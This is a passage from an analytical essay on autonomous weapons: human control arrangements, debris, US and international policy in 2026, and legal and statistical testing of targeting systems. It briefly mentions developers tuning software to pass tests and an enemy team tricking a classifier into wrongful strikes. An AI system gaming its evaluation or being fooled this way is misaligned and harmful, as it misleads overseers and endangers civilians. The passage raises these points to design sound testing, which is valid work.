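Software can track known fragments and predict close approaches, but forecasting how an enemy craft will break up is much harder. NASA has a program that models debris clouds, based on laboratory tests and measurements from seven catastrophic collisions in space, but that is a very small sample for predicting how an unfamiliar warship would break up. The American collateral damage method does not cover satellites in orbit.

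Commanders can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing a suitable weapon. The *Woomera Manual* treats that choice as an important precaution. There are many ways to neutralise a satellite without smashing it, such as blinding its sensors with a laser. If an attacker must destroy something, debris from a low orbit usually falls back sooner. A machine that carried only explosive missiles would have no choice of weapon, so whoever armed it would already have made part of the proportionality judgement.

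### Does distance force autonomy?

Some writers argue that weapons in space must act autonomously because signals take too long to reach Earth. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* calls autonomy "an absolute physical necessity" and gives the example of a satellite in geosynchronous orbit with seconds to escape an approaching threat. That orbit is 35,786 kilometres up, so a radio signal takes only about 0.24 seconds to travel down and back. The distance therefore does not rule out a human decision in this example, though the short warning and the chain of command may.

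A person has time to make the decision when the warning time is longer than the signal's round trip, the time needed to think and the time needed to act combined. An object detected 3,000 kilometres away and closing at 10 kilometres per second arrives in 300 seconds. If an interceptor needs 100 seconds and an officer needs 60, that leaves 140 seconds for the signal's round trip.

| Where the attack happens | Signal to Earth and back | Could an officer on Earth decide? |
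|---|---|---|
| Geosynchronous orbit | 0.24 seconds | Yes |
| Near the Moon | About 2.6 seconds | Yes |
| Near Mars | About 6 to 44 minutes | No |

On these figures, an officer on Earth could control the defence of a habitat up to 21 million kilometres away, about 55 times the distance to the Moon. Near Mars, people on the spot or a machine would have to decide instead. A crewed habitat would already have people there, so distance alone would require autonomy only where nobody was close enough to decide.

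Short warning times are a better argument for autonomy. If the same object is first detected at 100 kilometres, it arrives in ten seconds, too soon for even an officer on the habitat to respond. A laser gives no warning, because its beam arrives as soon as any light that could reveal it. Neither a person nor a machine can react before the first hit. An enemy may also jam the link, as The Space Review points out, and then a short signal delay doesn't help.

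Waiting for a person to decide can also cause deaths. Suppose a crewed freighter from another planet has a failed engine and is heading straight for a habitat at 10 kilometres per second. If it is blown up, the wreckage continues at nearly the same speed. Suppose also that the explosion spreads 100,000 dangerous fragments evenly over a disc whose radius grows by 100 metres per second. If the freighter breaks up 200 seconds before arrival, the disc is 20 kilometres in radius when it reaches the habitat, and about 80 fragments hit a habitat with a frontal area of one square kilometre. If an officer takes another minute to decide, the disc is only 14 kilometres in radius and about 160 fragments hit.

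But the freighter is a civilian craft in trouble, and the officer could use that minute to call its crew. If the crew still have small thrusters that can push the freighter sideways at 10 metres per second, it will miss the habitat's centre by 1.4 kilometres even after the delay, which is enough to clear a round habitat of that size. A program that could only fire or hold fire could not contact the crew.

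### Golden Dome

The most ambitious real plan for automated weapons in orbit is Golden Dome, an American missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025. It would include interceptors in low orbit that could hit missiles while their engines are burning, in mid-flight or as they glide towards a target. The constellation does not exist yet and might need thousands of interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

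Twelve companies are building interceptor prototypes under agreements worth up to $3.2 billion. In August 2026 all twelve were moving on to the second of four test stages, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI*. The Space Force plans flight tests starting in 2027 and a test against a missile in flight in 2029, and could start buying interceptors in 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*.

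General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September that its command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and become more and more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system must not take once it has. They believe a large attack would leave no time for a human to decide on each shot.

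They are probably right, but because of the number of missiles rather than the distance. A signal from low orbit can reach the ground in a few hundredths of a second. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, the sensors need 40 seconds to confirm the launch, and the interceptor needs 100 seconds to arrive. An officer then has 40 seconds, which may be enough to judge one launch, but a hundred launches at once would leave only 0.4 seconds for each.

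A mistake is also more likely with a single launch. A rocket carrying astronauts can look much like a missile in its first minutes, while a hundred rockets rising together from missile silos are hard to mistake for civilian launches. So checking is most useful for a single launch, which is also when an officer has the most time to do it.

Debris has had less public attention than speed or cost. When an interceptor hits a missile whose engines are still burning, most of the missile's wreckage falls back to Earth, possibly on a country uninvolved in the war. The interceptor starts at orbital speed, so some of its fragments may stay in orbit. Mid-flight interceptions can happen well above today's space stations, and some fragments could cross the stations' altitude on the way down. Guetlein did not list debris among the four test stages he described, which cover the interceptor's design, its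 construction, whether it works in space and whether it works with the rest of Golden Dome. Officials will then consider whether they can afford the interceptors and produce enough of them.

If a nuclear missile is heading for a city, stopping it would be proportionate almost regardless of how much debris that created. The same debris would be much harder to justify if the missile had a conventional warhead and was heading for an empty airfield. While the missile's engines are still burning, the interceptor's sensors may be unable to distinguish between the two cases.

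## Who should make the judgement, and when

The officer in the strait set a limit of six casualties and left the software to apply it. He could instead have kept the decision to fire for himself, or let the software fire while he watched, ready to stop it. These arrangements differ in how much he knows when he decides and in what the weapon does if he doesn't respond.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, gives the usual names for three levels of human control over a weapon. A human is "in the loop" if an operator selects each target or specific group of targets, "on the loop" if the operator can monitor and halt the weapon, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no further intervention once switched on.

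The same machine can fit more than one of these descriptions. The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator had to make the final decision on each target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). New orders could remove that step without any change to the drone.

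### Approving each strike

An officer who approves each strike can use the latest information. If the freighter has just lowered its boats to pick up survivors, he can see this and refuse. If he doesn't respond, the weapon holds fire.

Human approval protects civilians only if the person giving it has time to think and some source of information besides the software. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation.

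People also tend to trust a computer's advice over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that monitored the instruments and was usually right. These volunteers did worse at monitoring than those without a computer, missing more problems when the computer failed to report them. They also sometimes followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

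Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn used a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it slightly, people who knew a little trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short training course could make operators trust AI too much. Neither experiment tested soldiers in combat, where fear and noise might strengthen the bias or make people more suspicious of AI.

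Evidence from real wars is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. In 2003, Patriot crews accepted the label "missile" for a friendly aircraft. One Israeli officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked, approved dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. (The Israeli military disputes the magazine's account.) The Vincennes crew made the opposite error by misreading accurate data, so an officer who distrusts his computer is not necessarily safer.

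In the invented 50-ship strait, the classifier wrongly flags an average of 0.96 freighters. If an officer with a camera and several minutes rejects 80% of these errors, the weapon hits an average of 0.96 × 0.2 = 0.19 freighters. If he has ten seconds and rejects only 10%, it hits 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.86, close to the 0.96 it would hit with no check. A government could truthfully say in both cases that a human approved every strike.

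### Supervising with the power to stop

A supervised weapon, such as a Patriot battery in automatic mode, fires unless someone intervenes. This saves the time needed for approval, but the supervisor has to notice a mistake, decide to act and get the order to the weapon before it fires. After several hundred correct engagements in a row, the supervisor is unlikely to be watching closely.

He may also have several weapons to watch. Suppose he needs 15 seconds to check a target, and each weapon fires after 30 seconds unless he stops it. If six weapons select targets at the same moment, he can check two, and the other four fire unchecked. If the weapons had needed his approval, those four would have held fire. When he is overloaded, then, enemies may escape if the weapons need his approval, and civilians may die if the weapons fire without it.

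Stopping can also take longer than the designers expect, as the five-minute delay on the Gettysburg showed. If a missile cannot receive an order to turn away, the supervisor cannot stop it after launch.

### Setting limits beforehand

A commander who sets limits the evening before can think calmly, consult a lawyer and ask for more intelligence. But he has to predict the situation in which the weapon will fire. He can make the prediction easier by limiting the type of target, the area, how long the weapon is active and the number of strikes.

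Suppose two freighters an hour enter a patrol area, and the weapon wrongly flags 2% of freighters. If active for six hours, it would meet 12 freighters, and the chance of wrongly flagging at least one would be 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If active for half an hour, it would meet one, and the chance would be 2%. A one-strike limit would not make the first strike less likely to be a mistake, but it would prevent the weapon from sinking a second freighter.

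The main weakness is that nobody is there to notice when the situation changes. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks, some of which might never have belonged to the formation, and whether the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked unlawfully.

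American policy already contains a partial remedy. Weapons must complete their attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and if they can't, they must break off or get further instructions from an operator. That would help if the tanks had left the area, but not if they were still there and their crews had surrendered.

### The Red Cross position and its critics

The ICRC has the most demanding view of what a commander must foresee. It expects him to assess every possible strike before activating the system, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. It supports this view with a treaty on mines, under which several of the rules on attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays a mine, no matter how much later someone steps on it.

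The updated version of its position paper, from March 2026, would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, and would let armed forces use them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also forbid aiming them at people, because people's legal status can change too quickly. A soldier who matches a target profile may be wounded or surrendering a minute later, and no list of sensor readings could cover all the ways people move and behave in a war.

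The ICRC would also ban weapons whose effects users cannot predict or explain, such as those whose software keeps learning after activation. It compares using one to firing blindly. It thinks existing law already forbids many of these uses, but wants a treaty to make the limits explicit.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, put the opposing case in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued, as Wood later did, that the law governs how commanders use a weapon. They added that it doesn't require a person to take part in each strike. They would have people set cautious target values before the weapon is used near civilians, much like Zając's price tags. In their view, the person who sends the weapon remains responsible. They also warned that a ban would be premature and could deprive commanders of a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than the alternatives.

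Russia and the United States have also argued that existing law is sufficient. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service briefing, adds that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

Both camps expect a person to judge before launch, and both would accept an attack on a destroyer in an empty ocean. They disagree about whether commanders should decide case by case when civilians are near. Fixed restrictions are easier to enforce, because an investigator can more easily establish whether a weapon was aimed at people than whether a commander's forecast was reasonable. But they can also rule out a less harmful weapon. Wood's armed drone would kill fewer civilians in the enemy headquarters than a bomb, but it would break two of the restrictions.

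The case for fixed categories is strongest for weapons aimed at people, because a surrender can turn a lawful target into a protected person in seconds. The case is weaker for missile defence, because a rule that civilians must be absent, read literally, would forbid automatic interception above cities, where interceptors save the most lives. A treaty with such a rule would need an exception for missile defence.

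### The freighter and the missile

The best arrangement depends largely on what happens when the officer doesn't respond in time. Suppose he is overloaded and misses one alert in four, but judges correctly whenever he does respond.

At sea, if the operator only supervises, the weapon fires at a quarter of the wrongly flagged freighters, or 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24 freighters, with about five people aboard on average. If the weapon needs the operator's approval, it holds fire on a quarter of the flagged hostile ships, or about 0.5 ships, but the operator can usually return to them a few minutes later.

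Suppose each missile heading for the city would kill 40 people, and an interceptor works 80% of the time. If the interceptors need the operator's approval, the 25% of alerts he misses would lead to an expected 0.25 × 0.8 × 40 = 8 additional deaths per missile, with no later chance to approve the launch. If he only supervises, the software might shoot down something else while he is busy. If one alert in 10,000 is an airliner with 290 people aboard, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.8 × 290 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.006 lives per alert.

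| Arrangement | Striking the destroyer beside the freighter | Intercepting a missile heading for the city |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each strike | Best protection for the crew, if the officer has a camera or other independent information | Often too slow, especially with six missiles in the air |
| A person supervises | An overlooked mistake may sink the freighter | Suitable if there is almost no other air traffic |
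| A commander sets limits beforehand | Unsafe alone, because the ships' positions and the destroyer's value change within minutes | Suitable for fast objects on a path to the city, with a supervisor |

In the missile case, whether supervision or approval is better depends on the air traffic. If one alert in five were an airliner, roughly the share of friendly aircraft among Patriot's targets in 2003, unchecked shots under supervision would kill an average of 11.6 people per alert, while missiles that got past under approval would kill 6.4. The defenders would then do better to require approval, or to close the airspace before switching to automatic mode.

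Ninety seconds may still be too short for a careful decision about the destroyer. The officer could set his limit of six expected casualties, but have the permission to fire lapse after two minutes unless he renews it. Four minutes later, when the destroyer's launchers are burning and the freighter has turned to help, he would have to look at the scene again before anyone could fire. If the enemy jams his link, the permission lapses and the anti-ship missile stays in its launcher, while the interceptors go on defending the city.

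American rules partly distinguish the two cases. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts certain supervised systems from its special senior review if they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks and fire only at objects, not people. In a memo signed on 28 September, the Pentagon tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using anti-drone weapons, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is sensible when a drone is approaching a barracks, but in the case of the ship beside the freighter, it could push an officer to fire when he had time to look again.

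### Two objections to a perfectly accurate machine

Even if engineers built a weapon that never mistook a freighter for a warship and never exceeded the limits people set for it, two objections would remain.

One objection concerns human dignity. Heyns and others think a person should have to consider the human being who will die. A machine that fires because a target's heat and shape match a profile treats its victim as a set of measurements. It cannot understand what it means to take a life, or show mercy when the law would permit killing. On this view, a more accurate machine would still be wrong to use, because the objection is to how the person dies.

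The best reply is that war has never met this standard. A gunner shelling a trench knows nothing about the men in it, and it is hard to see why killing them with a shell is more respectful than killing them with a weapon that picks its targets by sensor. Most people would probably also rather face a weapon less likely to kill them than one whose operator had thought about them. But the gunner has at least decided to attack that trench at that time, whereas someone who releases an anti-personnel drone for a week may have decided nothing about the people it finds. The objection therefore applies most strongly to weapons that hunt people, less to a strike on a crewed destroyer, and hardly at all to intercepting a missile.

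The other objection is that nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that it would be unfair to blame programmers for choices they could not foresee, or commanders for actions they could not control, and that punishing a machine makes no sense. He thought it wrong to use weapons if nobody could justly be held responsible for the killings. Before the November talks in Geneva, Human Rights Watch similarly warned of an "erosion of accountability" in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

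Sparrow was mainly worried about unlawful killings. A perfectly accurate machine might avoid those but would still kill civilians lawfully. If the strike on the destroyer killed a sailor on the freighter, his widow could reasonably ask why his death was acceptable, and the software's output would show only that the expected harm was below six.

Schmitt and Thurnher would hold the officer who set the limit and switched on the weapon responsible. The ICRC also insists that people remain accountable for judging whether an attack is lawful, and cannot hand that judgement to a machine. Article 91 of Protocol I makes the state responsible too, for everything members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The state can therefore owe compensation even if no individual can be convicted of a crime.

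This reply works if the officer considered the case. An officer who accepted six casualties to stop this destroyer during the next two minutes can explain his reasons to the widow. A general who approved a target profile for an entire sea for a month can take the blame, but he can't explain why her husband's death was worth it, because he never thought about a case like his. Armed forces could reduce this problem by requiring a named officer to record each limit, the reasons for it and when it expires.

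### American policy in 2026

The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and last revised it publicly in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That judgement can consist of deciding beforehand how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so the directive permits all three arrangements.

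Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The deputy defence secretary can waive this requirement for "urgent military need", but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. According to Just Security, a natural reading of the directive is that the United States does not currently authorise fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, though the Pentagon has never said so directly.

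Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not make clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. The American government has replied that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because different weapons and situations need different levels. The comparison between the freighter and the missile supports this reply. But a flexible standard restrains commanders only if someone specifies what it requires for each weapon, which the word "appropriate" alone does not do.

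On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Senator Ruben Gallego warned a week later that weakening the safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". The deadline passed on 3 September. Military Times was still citing the 2023 version two weeks later, and no new version appears to have become public by early December.

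Other documents suggest a move from human approval to human supervision. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns that relying on AI alone creates serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. In November its technology chief, Emil Michael, said there must be "appropriate human judgment at every level", according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*.

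Supervision needs people and money, and both appear to be short. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach staff the responsible AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

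The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The mission statement it quotes is about building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and does not mention human judgement.

The government has also rejected giving a weapon's supplier a say. In February the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system on which American forces depend. A reasonable argument for this is that a supplier is outside the chain of command and knows little about a particular battle. But the memorandum removes one outside check, so the directive's wording matters more. Congress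 may supply another check. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in July, while the House version left more to the Pentagon. It calls the Senate rules' prospects uncertain.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group adopted a final report by consensus. The report contains elements for a possible instrument but leaves its legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026).

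States have long disagreed over how to word human involvement. The expert group agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully. In 2022 a group of 70 states went further and called for "appropriate control, judgment and involvement". The United States prefers "judgment", which it maintains does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander who sets limits and then loses contact with the weapon has exercised judgement, but it is doubtful whether he has control. A treaty that required control during the attack could rule out the third arrangement unless a supervisor could also intervene.

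The member states' review conference began on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

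In Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president explained that it settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The experts now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. They are also meant to separate the weapons that states could prohibit from those they could only regulate.

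Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly a month earlier. Those states could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s after talks under the same convention disappointed them. Doing so would probably produce stricter rules sooner, but the treaty would not bind the military powers that stayed out.

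## Testing a system before trusting it

States that have joined Protocol I must review a new weapon before they use it, whatever the Geneva talks produce. The defenders' navy would have to review any system that applies the officer's limit of six casualties, and the reviewers would rely heavily on test results.

### The legal review of new weapons

Under Article 36 of Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state may set up a standing committee for this review or assign it to one official. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, accepts that even a battlefield commander could conduct the review, but doubts that this would work for complex AI. The reviewer has to understand how engineers trained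 and tested the software, and a commander usually cannot consult them during a battle.

A state that buys a weapon abroad cannot rely on a review by the seller or another government. According to the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, the duty to review weapons covers off-the-shelf purchases and weapons that are new only to the buyer. This makes sense because a classifier that works in the Baltic may fail in a strait full of wooden fishing boats.

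Many members of the protocol probably ignore the duty to review new weapons. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel also conduct them, although neither has joined the protocol. The United States treats its reviews as policy, not as a duty under customary law. Governments usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are.

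Reviewers must check the weapon's normal or expected use against all the international law that binds their state, including human rights and environmental law. They can't approve future attacks as proportionate, because proportionality depends on the circumstances of each attack. Buchan says they should instead ask whether the weapon makes the proportionality rule harder to follow, and attach conditions to its use if it does. He imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. Its reviewer would give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. If no conditions are adequate, the state may not use the weapon.

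Software that only recommends targets may need a review too. Buchan counts Lavender as a "means of warfare", equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, even though people make the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it could skip such software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. The Minab school strike supports this, because the reported fault was in the targeting data, not the missiles.

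### When changed software needs a new review

Buchan would require another review after a material change to the weapon or a change in the state's legal obligations, such as a new treaty on autonomous weapons. A material change would include turning a program that defends a state's own networks into one that attacks the enemy's, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life.

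The American directive on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a new senior review for a modified version of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. New enemy tactics alone do not trigger that review if nobody has modified the weapon, though they may call for more tests. (The directive's exemption for supervised defensive systems applies here too.)

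It is hard to know in advance whether a change to a ship classifier is material. Suppose engineers retrain one on 5,000 new pictures. The old version wrongly flagged 2% of every type of civilian ship. The new one wrongly flags 30% of dredgers and 1% of every other type. If one civilian ship in a hundred is a dredger, the overall false-alarm rate has fallen to about 1.3%, but the weapon is now a serious danger to dredger crews. A description of the update would not reveal this. A sensible rule would be to repeat the automated tests after every update and send the weapon back to the lawyers if any important error rate rises.

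A weapon that keeps learning in battle could change between one shot and the next. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, write that such weapons "almost certainly" cannot undergo the testing armed forces need before using them. Wood also defends autonomous weapons as lawful tools, so this is not a general objection to autonomy.

American officials are under pressure to review some weapons faster. The September memo on counter-drone weapons requires lawyers to finish a review within ten days of getting the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov. It also bars the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that a version dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or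 denial as a "risk of inaction". Ten days may be enough to review a simple jammer with complete test results, but a reviewer who wants another month of trials for a gun that picks its own targets near an airport now has to justify the delay.

### A test programme in order

Testers should start by defining where, and against what, the system may be used. For an anti-ship missile, they might specify two classes of destroyer, visibility of at least two miles, and no other vessel within 500 metres of the target. This would rule out an automatic shot at the destroyer while the freighter is 400 metres behind it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices for a different kind of AI, which pursues goals through many steps. It concluded that testers cannot support broad claims about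 such systems but may be able to support claims limited to a clearly bounded mission. Narrow systems are easier to test but also need clear boundaries.

The testers then build scenarios. Most should resemble the expected traffic, but many should cover rare and dangerous cases, such as a freighter seen head-on through haze, a warship disguised as a merchant ship, a fishing boat with a dead engine, and an airliner climbing from a military airfield with a broken transponder. Some should include falling wreckage, because a radar may register the pieces of one destroyed missile as several new missiles. Testers should keep some scenarios from the developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass. They can also use published scenarios. In July 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, launched a compendium of realistic scenarios for autonomous weapons, according to the peace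 network TRANSCEND (2026).

Before the first trial, the testers set a separate pass mark for each kind of error. These pass marks are invented:

| Error | Highest acceptable rate | Trials needed if none goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fires at an airliner | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Fires at a freighter | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Ignores an order to stop | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Fails to engage an incoming missile | 1 in 100 | 300 |

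The last row is necessary because a system that never fired would pass the first two tests. The American directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It makes officials responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains no numbers.

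Next, a separate team plays the enemy. The directive requires confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries", so the team should be free to change its methods after every trial. It should also know the target profile, as a real enemy might. The team would try to get a disguised warship past the system and to make the system shoot at a ferry. It should record how long each successful trick took to find and what it cost, because an enemy is more likely to discover tricks that are quick and cheap to find.

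Finally, the system goes to sea without control of any weapons. It records what it would have attacked while a human crew makes the real decisions. The crew should not see its output at first, because they might start agreeing with it. Investigators later check every disagreement, and a sample of the agreements, against port records, photographs and radio logs. They can't assume the crew was right, even when the system agreed, because crews make mistakes, as the crew of the Vincennes did when it shot down an airliner.

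Trials at sea expose the system to real weather, clutter and broken equipment. But they include few attacks, and nobody sees how the enemy would have reacted if the system had fired.

### What 30,000 clean trials would show

Suppose the system has the same chance p of a wrongful engagement in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of completing n trials without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Testers want the highest value of p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, when n is large,

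p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the result is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. After 300 clean trials, the real rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that it is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials.

A good system can still fail this test. If its real error rate is one in 50,000, five times better than required, it has only about a 55% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a mistake. The testers could allow one mistake, but they would then need about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. They must decide this before the test begins, because testers who keep extending a test until the system passes will eventually approve some bad systems. If engineers repair the fault, the count goes back to zero, since the earlier trials tested a different program.

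At 20 a day, 30,000 live trials would take just over four years, so most will have to be simulations. A hundred computers that each need 30 seconds per trial could finish in two and a half hours and repeat the tests after every software update. But if the manufacturer updates the software every two weeks, no version will last through a two-month voyage for trials at sea.

### Why the real error rate may be higher

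Simulated trials are often near copies of one another. Suppose testers make 30,000 trials from 300 basic scenarios by slightly changing the weather and the ships' positions 100 times in each. If a system that handles one version correctly nearly always handles the other 99, the testers have learned little more than they would from 300 trials. A rough correction for this is

effective trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

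where m is the number of versions of each scenario and r measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If r is 0.5, the 30,000 trials are worth about 594, and the upper bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 200.

The total can also hide how few trials covered a particular case. If only 60 of the 30,000 trials included a dredger, the upper bound for dredgers alone is about 5%.

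A simulation also contains only what its programmers thought to include. Suppose it leaves out 1% of the situations that occur at sea, and the system makes a wrongful attack in a tenth of those. Even if the system never made a mistake in simulation, its real error rate is at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the pass mark. More simulated trials would not reveal this. Testers have to recreate some real encounters in the simulator and check that the system behaves the same way there as it did at sea.

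An intelligent enemy causes a deeper problem, because the calculation assumes that situations arise by chance. A system that fails in one situation in 20,000 will probably pass a test that requires a failure rate of no more than one in 10,000, provided the testers allow for a few mistakes. But if an enemy can recreate that situation at will, the system may fail every time. The system therefore needs to do well both in random trials, which measure how often it fails by accident, and against the team playing the enemy, which tests how hard it is to make it fail on purpose.

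Testing provides even weaker statistical evidence about the language model the defenders might use to read incoming messages. Richard and colleagues point out that when an AI acts in many steps, an early variation affects everything that follows, so testers can't assume that repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process. If the model retains earlier messages, its behaviour may also change from week to week without any declared update. Their conclusions come mostly from documents, not experiments, and secret military programmes may have better methods.

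### Scoring a judgement with no agreed answer

These calculations require a clear definition of a wrongful engagement. Shooting at a neutral grain ship clearly counts, but experienced officers may disagree about whether an attack on a missile launcher beside a farm does. Testers can still look for bad judgement in four ways.

Testers can compare the system's judgments with those of a panel. Suppose ten officers and lawyers assess 200 cases, and at least nine of them agree on 120. If the system matches their shared judgment in 114 of those, it scores 95%. The score doesn't cover the other 80 cases, which are the difficult ones, and the panel members may share a prejudice. Testers should publish how many cases they left out, and commanders should not let the system decide such cases on its own.

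Testers can check whether a system is consistent by changing details that should not affect its judgment, such as the country's name or the order of the facts. The tests on language models showed that some systems fail this check. Passing it does not show that a system judges proportionality well, because a program that approved every attack would also pass.

Testers can also change one fact that does matter. Almost everyone would agree that the casualty limit for striking a launcher should be lower if the launcher is empty, even though nobody can prove that eight is the right limit for a loaded one. A system with Zając's fixed values would fail this test because its limit would stay at eight. The test checks the direction of the change but not the size of the limit, so a program that accepted 600 casualties for a loaded launcher and 500 for an empty one would pass. It also covers only the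 facts that testers think to change. If a language model chooses which reports to read, changing one fact may lead it to read different reports, and the testers may not know whether the fact or the reports altered its answer.

Finally, testers can remove essential information, such as the number of people aboard the freighter. The system should then hold fire, ask for the number or hand the decision to an officer. A system that always refused would pass all of these tests, so each incomplete case needs a matching case with complete information in which refusing is wrong. Refusing is also not always safe when information is missing. If a missile is 20 seconds from a crowded district, defenders may have to shoot it down without knowing who lives where the wreckage would fall.

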